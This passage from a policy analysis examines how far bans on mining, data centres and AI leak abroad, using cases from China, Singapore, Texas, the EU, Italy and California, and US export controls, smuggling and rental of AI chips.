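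Bitcoin's payment rule gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. The software issues the same number of coins per block whoever mines them, and after each reset of the difficulty, blocks arrive at the same rate as before. If total income is *R* and world computing power is *H*, each unit of power earns *R*/*H*. When 38% of the power disappears, each remaining unit earns *R*/(0.62*H*), or 61% more. A miner in Texas who had been making $100 a day would make about $161 at the same Bitcoin price without buying any new machines. Old machines that had been losing money become profitable again, and anyone with spare electricity has a reason to buy more machines, until competition brings earnings back down to costs.

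Mining power tends to return to whatever level mining income will support. A ban in one country can lower that level only by making mining more expensive, for instance by cutting miners off from Sichuan's hydropower, and the output of bitcoins hardly changes. Ordinary industries recover less fully. If a government closed 38% of the world's battery plants, the remaining makers would expand, but they wouldn't replace all the lost output because higher prices would lead some customers to buy fewer batteries. AI-run companies selling drafting or software would recover more like battery makers than like miners.

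The ban may have added more emissions abroad than it cut in China. Cambridge cites research suggesting that it increased Bitcoin's overall environmental damage, which could have happened if the replacement electricity was dirtier. But if Beijing mainly wanted less mining in China, it got about half of what it wanted, so the ban was more successful than it looks from the world total.

### Singapore and Johor

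Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud services and AI, are much harder to move than Bitcoin mines. Singapore, a small island with little spare land or electricity, was already one of Asia's main data-centre locations when its government stopped approving new ones in 2019. By 2020, data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity. The government partly lifted the pause in January 2022. It invited firms to compete for limited capacity under strict efficiency rules, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts (MW) to four applicants. By 2024, the country had about 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity, and the government said it would make room for at least 300 MW more.

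A causeway about a kilometre long connects Singapore to the Malaysian state of Johor. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and data takes only a millisecond or two to travel between a data centre there and a customer in Singapore. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in Johor in 2021 and about 1,600 MW in 2024. The 2024 figure includes projects under construction, committed or only planned, and only a few hundred megawatts were running.

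Singapore's pause helped to start Johor's boom. Operators based in Singapore that couldn't build at home were among the first to build across the strait. But the pause can account for only part of the growth, although people often describe the boom as overflow from Singapore. Suppose that Singapore would otherwise have added 150 MW a year, about a tenth of what it had in 2024. Over three years it would have forgone 450 MW. Even if all of that had gone to Johor, it would make up 28% of the 1,600 MW. If the tight limits after 2022 are counted as a continuation of the pause, the period becomes five years and the share rises to 47%.

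The timing also suggests that the pause explains only part of Johor's growth. Most of that growth came after the pause had formally ended, when demand for AI was rising fast everywhere. Some of the new campuses each have more capacity than Singapore awarded in all of 2023, and could hardly have fitted on the island under any policy. Malaysia's national electricity company also began offering data centres faster grid connections in 2023. Leakage from Singapore's pause may therefore have been high, even close to complete, and still explain less than half of Johor's boom.

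Singapore let existing data centres keep running during the pause, and sites approved before 2019 continued to open, so the government diverted growth without displacing an industry. Johor's government has since restricted growth too, rejecting nearly 30% of the data-centre applications it considered in 2024, largely because of concern about water and power.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main electricity grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large users and stopped approving data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to start up. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits as well. He lost re-election on 3 November, and two weeks later the regulator was issuing permits again. National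 Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign, as of 28 November, that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, though some reports had treated the return of permits as the end of the whole freeze. ERCOT's audit reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility regulator plans to discuss them a week later.

Projects asking for 474 gigawatts (GW) were in ERCOT's queue, more than five times the grid's record demand, but many will never be built, and some developers had filed duplicate requests. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it left 302 GW out of the first group study. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* says the halt on permits put almost a fifth of the American pipeline of 253 GW at risk of delay. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research firm Rystad Energy, forecasts a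 much smaller delay. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January. Rystad thinks that a pause lasting until new rules took effect in September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, most of which would still start running by the end of 2030, and that one lasting a year longer would delay more than 10 GW.

These forecasts are of delay rather than departure. No clear case of a project leaving Texas because of the pause had emerged by late November, though four months is a short time in which to look for one. KERA News' *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation, following Trump criticism* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all signalled that they would meet Abbott's conditions, which included supplying their own power and using less water. This was the companies' first response, rather than a threat to leave. Hinojosa replied that the rules must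 have been written for the regulated companies, since those companies had cheered them.

Developers could avoid the pause without leaving Texas. It didn't cover data centres that made their own electricity, approved projects already under construction, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Within days, a law-firm briefing, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider routes that bypassed ERCOT. About half of the state's planned data-centre capacity was due to generate at least some of its own power. The September order made this harder, because gas-fired generators need air permits. But in October environmental groups noticed that permits for data-centre construction were still going through,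 and the regulator had to shut down its automated filing system and make applicants file on paper.

Leaving would also have cost money. By 24 July most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's study, or $25 million for a 500 MW campus. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdrew would get back 20% of what remained after the utility's costs, at most $5 million. Other states were also becoming less welcoming. New York had imposed a moratorium in July, and *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting to Hit Pause* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) describes how far the idea had spread by November. Virginia will ask for 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or up to $750 million for the same campus.

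In the gap between two pauses, builders instead hurried to get permits before Hinojosa took office, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Rystad Energy expects some to apply for stormwater permits earlier than they need them so that they can start clearing land. The first permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). A government that announced a halt on AI-run companies months in advance could expect a similar rush, and might face a larger industry when the halt began.

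### How portable an AI data centre is

Most of the data centres that Texas and Singapore stopped had not been built yet. A halt on AI-run companies would shut down working data centres, and their owners, like those of a closed battery plant, would have much stronger reasons to rebuild abroad. How fast they could rebuild would depend on which parts of a data centre they could move.

A data-centre building can't be moved, and a replacement needs a great deal of power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that six of the eight buildings at the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is building for OpenAI's Stargate project, together draw 618 MW. That is roughly 100 MW each, all of which turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove. A host needs a grid connection or a power station of that size, along with transformers, cooling equipment and often water. Even firms with land, money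 and permits struggle to build on schedule. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction is pushing nearly a third of the American capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than political pauses are. The need for workers ties a campus to its location much less. Oracle promises 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but the *Texas Tribune* put the number needed to run it at about 100.

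The AI system itself can be moved abroad in minutes. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and a copy works as well as the original. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file would cross a border in about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. The owner could send it before a halt took effect and keep copies in several countries, much as LoPucki's algorithm would keep a company in each of ten jurisdictions.

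Copies still need chips to run on, which limits leakage at first. Suppose a state with 40% of the world's AI computing orders a halt, and data centres elsewhere have room for a tenth more work. They would immediately take over 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, a leakage of 15%. To replace everything, they would have to grow by two thirds. The shortage would raise the price of computing abroad and encourage firms to build, as the Bitcoin software's payments did, but AI data centres take years to build, whereas the miners needed six months.

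The chips from the closed data centres could shorten that time if they were allowed out. If each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 100 MW building holds 50,000 of them. Nvidia packs 72 into a rack weighing well over a tonne, so the racks would weigh around a thousand tonnes in total, roughly the load of ten large cargo planes. The owners would have more trouble finding somewhere to run them. Old Bitcoin mines are one possibility, since they already have land and a power supply, and publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing. Converting a mine still means installing the cooling and fast networks that miners never needed.

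A government trying to halt AI-run companies could stop AI chips at the border, whereas China let miners ship their machines abroad. Governments can also control beforehand who may buy the chips. Large AI data centres would also be harder to hide than Bitcoin mines. A miner can run a few hundred machines beside a remote hydroelectric dam, but a campus that draws 600 MW needs power lines and cooling plant that satellites can see. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips at a time than training one, so small hidden sites could do some of that work. Enforcement also depends a good deal on how well developers could split training among such sites.

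## AI laws in Europe and the United States

Texas and Singapore restricted data centres mainly because of the power, land and water they use. AI laws regulate the systems themselves, by restricting what developers' products may do or requiring developers to disclose certain information. Companies that oppose these laws often warn that strict rules will drive the industry elsewhere. If governments believe this, competition between them may already have weakened the rules, even though no AI law in Europe or the United States yet comes close to imposing a halt.

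### The race to the bottom and the Brussels effect

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules because each fears losing business to the others, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. William Cary accused Delaware of leading such a race in company law. Suppose two states each value a safety rule at 3, and each has firms worth 5 to it that will move to the other state if it alone drops the rule. Compared with having no rule in either state, each is 3 better off if both keep it. If only one drops it, that state is 5 better off and the other is 2 worse off. Each state does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and lose the 3 they would have had by keeping it.

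The example assumes a firm escapes the rule by moving. If each state applies its rule to everyone who sells to its residents, a firm gains nothing by moving, and neither state has a reason to drop the rule.

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread instead. He called this the California effect, because other American states had adopted California's strict limits on car exhaust. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later called the European version the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for it:

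1. The market is so large that foreign firms don't want to lose it.
2. The government has regulators who can enforce its rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily leave. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can move.
5. Firms find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

Bradford said in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World* that "few companies can afford to abandon trading with Europe." The first four conditions let Europe control what foreign firms do in Europe, and the fifth extends its rules abroad. Other governments may also copy the rules, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the *de jure* effect. It calls voluntary compliance by firms outside the Union the *de facto* effect.

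Suppose an AI developer earns 100 a year after the cost of serving its customers, and 20 of that comes from Europe. Complying with a European rule costs it 4. A separate European version would cost another 3, while using the European version everywhere would reduce its earnings elsewhere by 1. Europe therefore adds 15 to its earnings if it uses one version everywhere, 13 if it makes two, and nothing if it leaves. The developer follows the European rule worldwide, even though no other government requires it to.

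### How far the AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on this kind of power. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the Union's market, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

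A fine based on worldwide turnover affects firms differently depending on how much of their business is in Europe. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. If it made half its sales in Europe, the fine would equal 6% of its annual European sales, and it would have good reason to stay and comply. If it made only 5% of its sales there, the fine would equal 60% of them, and it might leave rather than risk another fine.

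Whether the Act changes AI products outside Europe depends partly on how developers comply. In July 2026 the Union amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting how people use it. The first two change the model for users everywhere, unless the developer pays for a second model. A developer can apply filters and restrictions in Europe alone. Developers may still build the underlying ability to generate images, because the ban covers selling and using such systems.

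Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They accept Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after a European mandate as an example of the effect. But they argue that governments have tied AI too closely to industrial policy and geopolitical competition to let one jurisdiction set the standard. They expect countries to insist on their own rules where it matters most to them and to cooperate selectively elsewhere.

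### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy showed in 2023 that a regulator could quickly impose an order on an AI company based abroad. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had no office in the European Union at the time. On 20 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Garante then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had not told people enough about how it used that data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* dates the order to 31 March.

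OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The regulator published its terms on 12 April (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to be more open about its use of data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training its models on personal data. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the order (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023).

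OpenAI had good reasons to comply. It could meet the demands with notices, forms and some legal work. Refusing might have lost it much more than the Italian market, because Europe's other data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on the company. The Garante also gave OpenAI a way to resume service in Italy, and it continued its investigation after the service returned.

ChatGPT kept working outside Italy, and the order didn't close any data centres or interrupt any training. OpenAI was able to block access from a single country almost at once, so it didn't need to follow Italian rules everywhere. Even in Italy, anyone with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, could get around the block.

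### Products withheld from Europe

Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe instead of adapting them. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the European Union. Americans received the first features that October, but iPhone owners in the EU waited until the following spring. In September 2024 Meta released free models that could interpret images, but their licence excluded developers based in the EU.

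Withholding these products hurt Europeans more than it hurt Apple and Meta. Europeans who bought a new iPhone went without some of its advertised features for about five months, and European developers could not build on Meta's models while their foreign competitors could. Apple kept selling phones in Europe, and Meta lost little revenue because it did not charge for the models. Companies lose the least revenue when they withhold products that customers don't pay for separately, so they can pressure a government this way without giving up much.

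These cases show how the public could put pressure on its own government during a halt, when companies would be withholding far more than a few phone features. They are poor evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law, and Meta's dispute was mainly over data protection.

### Europe's delay and the argument from competitiveness

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and vehicles. Providers must document these systems, control the quality of their data and make sure people can oversee them. This oversight duty is one of the closest things in current law to a limit on AI-run companies.

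In July 2026 the Union postponed these duties through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems such as recruitment software now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Many AI developers will lose this exemption because they revise their products often, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant changes.

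European officials had already been arguing that lighter rules would make Europe more competitive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the argument to a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that excessive regulation could hold European companies back "compared to other blocs". In February 2025 the European Commission promised to reduce regulatory burdens to strengthen competitiveness. That September Draghi called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked for a pause (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). In October national leaders asked for ambitious simplification of digital rules. In November the Commission issued its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which discusses competitiveness first and then practical problems.

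Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) described the proposal as part of a wider retreat, as the EU had already weakened some environmental laws after businesses and the American government objected. A Commission official answered that "simplification is not deregulation".

The final law instead attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into specific technical steps, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duty. Without one, a company has to work out for itself what "human oversight" requires, and may get it wrong.

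The standards were late. According to a timetable published by the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties were due to begin, and the timetable still projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported the problem in April 2025, five months before Draghi asked for a pause. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that they could skip the final vote on a standard that had passed its public enquiry, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. They adopted a key standard, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality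 management system for EU AI Act*, three weeks before companies' duties were originally due to begin.

The Commission's first proposal fits this explanation well. It would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were ready, and no later than the dates that eventually became law. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the changes to the Act as narrow, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that lawmakers dropped the link to standards, so the duties will start on the fixed dates whether or not the standards exist. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had requested those dates. Fixed dates give industry certainty, but they also mean that another delay in the standards won't automatically postpone the duties again.

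Late standards don't explain every change in the Omnibus. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, a duty that doesn't depend on harmonised standards. Delaying the high-risk duties accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The final law kept a weaker version of the staff duty, under which companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

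Even the full saving is about €1 a year for each of the EU's 450 million residents, which is very little for a measure meant to make the EU more competitive. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the estimates as one-sided and warns that looser rules could entrench foreign companies in markets they already dominate. The Commission did not separately assess the proposal's impact because it considered the changes technical.

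The missing standards were probably reason enough for some delay, but competition with other blocs better explains why the Commission reopened the law so soon after it took effect and also reduced unrelated duties. This is some evidence of a race to the bottom, though not a fast one, because the Union kept the duties on general-purpose models, whose developers are mostly American and had the strongest political backing, and added the ban on intimate images.

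### Threats to leave California

California is home to many of the leading AI developers, so a threat to leave should influence lawmakers more there than in Europe. In 2024 its legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down completely. The shutdown requirement would have helped any government that later wanted a halt.

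Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's claim that companies would leave the state if the bill passed. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI said the bill would lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to seek opportunities elsewhere, and that the federal government should make the rules instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their offices, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers.

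The legislature passed the bill, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* recounts from its supporters' side, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He was clearly considering the industry's importance to the state, but nobody can tell how much the threats influenced him.

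OpenAI has used the same argument elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the company's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could slow progress enough to harm national security. The paper questions such claims and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. If China also regulates its developers, an American rule puts American developers at a smaller disadvantage than the warning implies.

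California eventually regulated its largest developers in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That December, the governor of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Her version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering its residents therapy conducted by AI. That law orders companies to stop one use of AI, but a developer can obey it and keep almost all its business.

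No clear case has emerged of a developer leaving California because of an AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, kept their headquarters in San Francisco after SB 53 passed, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas, but he blamed a California law on gender identity in schools, and he supported SB 1047. The threats to leave therefore look exaggerated. This evidence is weak, though, because SB 1047, the stricter bill, never took effect, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to move to escape a $1 million fine.

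The sequence of state laws also doesn't look much like a race to the bottom. If New York had been trying to attract developers with lighter rules, it could have passed no law. Instead it followed California, as Vogel would have predicted, although both states settled on much weaker requirements than California's legislature had first approved.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has more power than any company to undo state AI laws. Lancieri and colleagues describe a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so each law remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

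Lancieri and colleagues see the administration's removal of federal AI safety measures in January 2025 as an attempt to attract investment and a possible invitation for companies to move their operations to the United States. On this account, the federal government is competing with other countries, and the states' rules hinder it. A national law could also be stricter than any state's, and a developer would find it much harder to leave the country than to leave California. But the federal government has so far refused to slow AI development, so overriding the states would take power from the American governments most willing to restrain it.

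### A rule a firm can afford and an order to stop

OpenAI accepted Italy's terms because the Italian market was worth more to it than the cost of complying. But companies do give up very large markets when the terms are harsh enough. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, as Lancieri and colleagues note, and both continued to grow elsewhere.

The developer in the earlier example earned 20 of its 100 in Europe. Closing the European market would take away at most that 20, so Europe can make the developer accept any rule that costs it less than 20. If Europe ordered it to stop operating everywhere, obeying would cost it all 100, so it would leave Europe and keep the other 80. Even if countries accounting for 90 of the 100 gave the same order, the developer would do better to defy them and keep the remaining 10 than to obey and keep nothing.

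Closing enough markets could still stop a company from developing new models, because it has to pay for training however few customers it has. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it from Europe, and spends 60 on training. If it loses Europe, it has 80 left and can carry on. If countries that provide half its revenue shut it out, it has 50 left and can't keep spending 60 on training unless investors or a friendly government make up the difference. It could still run its existing models as long as the remaining customers covered the cost of serving them.

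## US export controls on AI chips

A state that controls the supply of chips can limit even AI developers that have no customers there, which it could not do by closing its market. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods or technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The US controls depend on chokepoints, stages of a supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can cut off everyone else. No other government has gone so far to slow a rival's AI development, although the United States has not tried to slow its own.

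### Who makes AI chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes EUV printing machines, which cost $200 million or more each. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source, which gives the US government some say over who may buy the machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never licensed the sale of one to China. Chinese factories can print fairly advanced chips on ASML's older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

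The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it in use. SK Hynix of South Korea had more than half the market for this memory in 2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest.

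Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia supplies nearly two thirds of the world's AI chips and Google a quarter, according to Epoch AI figures in HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. The Chinese company Huawei supplies 3%. All other companies, including AMD and Amazon, together supply less than a tenth.

A small state that sells company charters could not build this supply chain itself. The United States doesn't own all of it either, so its controls need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which makes other essential equipment and materials.

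### Controlling chips made abroad

Most of the chips that Washington wants to keep from China never touch American soil. It claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some goods made abroad as if they were American exports. A foreign manufacturer needs an American licence if its product meets these conditions:

1. The product is of a type the rule covers, such as an advanced processor.
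2. The manufacturer used certain American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology.
3. The product is going to a country, company or use that the rule covers.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip in Shanghai and orders it from TSMC. Although no American takes part in the sale, TSMC needs the US government's permission to deliver the chip, because its factories use American machines and its engineers rely on American design software. TSMC obeys because losing American machines, spare parts and software would hurt it far more than losing Chinese customers. Europe's power over foreign AI developers works in much the same way.

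In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It extended the rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, added versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment and put controls on high-bandwidth memory. By then, Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own controls on such equipment.

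The rule works only if the manufacturer knows who the customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese firm after a chip it had made for that firm turned up in a Huawei processor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a related loophole, which let factories and packaging firms self-certify that a Chinese designer's chip needed no licence. The US government closed it in November 2026. TSMC and Samsung then began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some Chinese phone makers, according to the *Financial Times*.

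### The first controls and the H20

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers containing them and the machines for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The score for computing power is the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the limit was 4,800. The H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

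Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China that calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought the H800 under the controls by dropping the test of data speed. It also added lower limits for chips that packed a lot of computing power into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370 on the rule's measure of computing power, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but has very fast memory, which makes it more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

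In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule to control exports of AI chips worldwide. It would have let eighteen close allies buy the chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could import, and kept the ban on sales to China. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

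In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed an export licence, so the company had to take a $5.5 billion charge on stock it had planned to sell in China, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). By August the administration had agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

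### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for such chips, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse.

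Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for selling the chips to China. These sales could not reduce the supply to American customers or exceed half the number of H200s that those customers received. Chinese buyers had to screen their own users. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the country. The government probably required this route partly so that it could tax the chips as imports, since the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

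By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* attributes these figures to a congressional committee and notes that approved sales may not have been completed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

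By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips. In August it began to let in limited numbers of H200s under its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

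The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 a chip, that would be only 120,000 chips. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping these products to China, but didn't explain why.

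### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies have had other ways to get Nvidia's chips throughout this period. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because researchers have to work from reported cases and other traces of the trade.

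Newer evidence suggests that smuggling continued on a large scale. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, says China has built several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. The developers could have obtained these chips only by smuggling or renting them.

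The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that Megaspeed had arranged to send billions of dollars' worth to China. The Justice Department is investigating the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He told the Senate on 3 December that he did not believe she was a spy and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. But he accepted that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

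### Rented chips

A Chinese company could also use the chips legally by renting them. The American licence requirement for advanced chips covers companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), so ByteDance needed a licence to buy them even for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. In Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, the consultant Paul Triolo calls this arrangement common in Southeast Asia.

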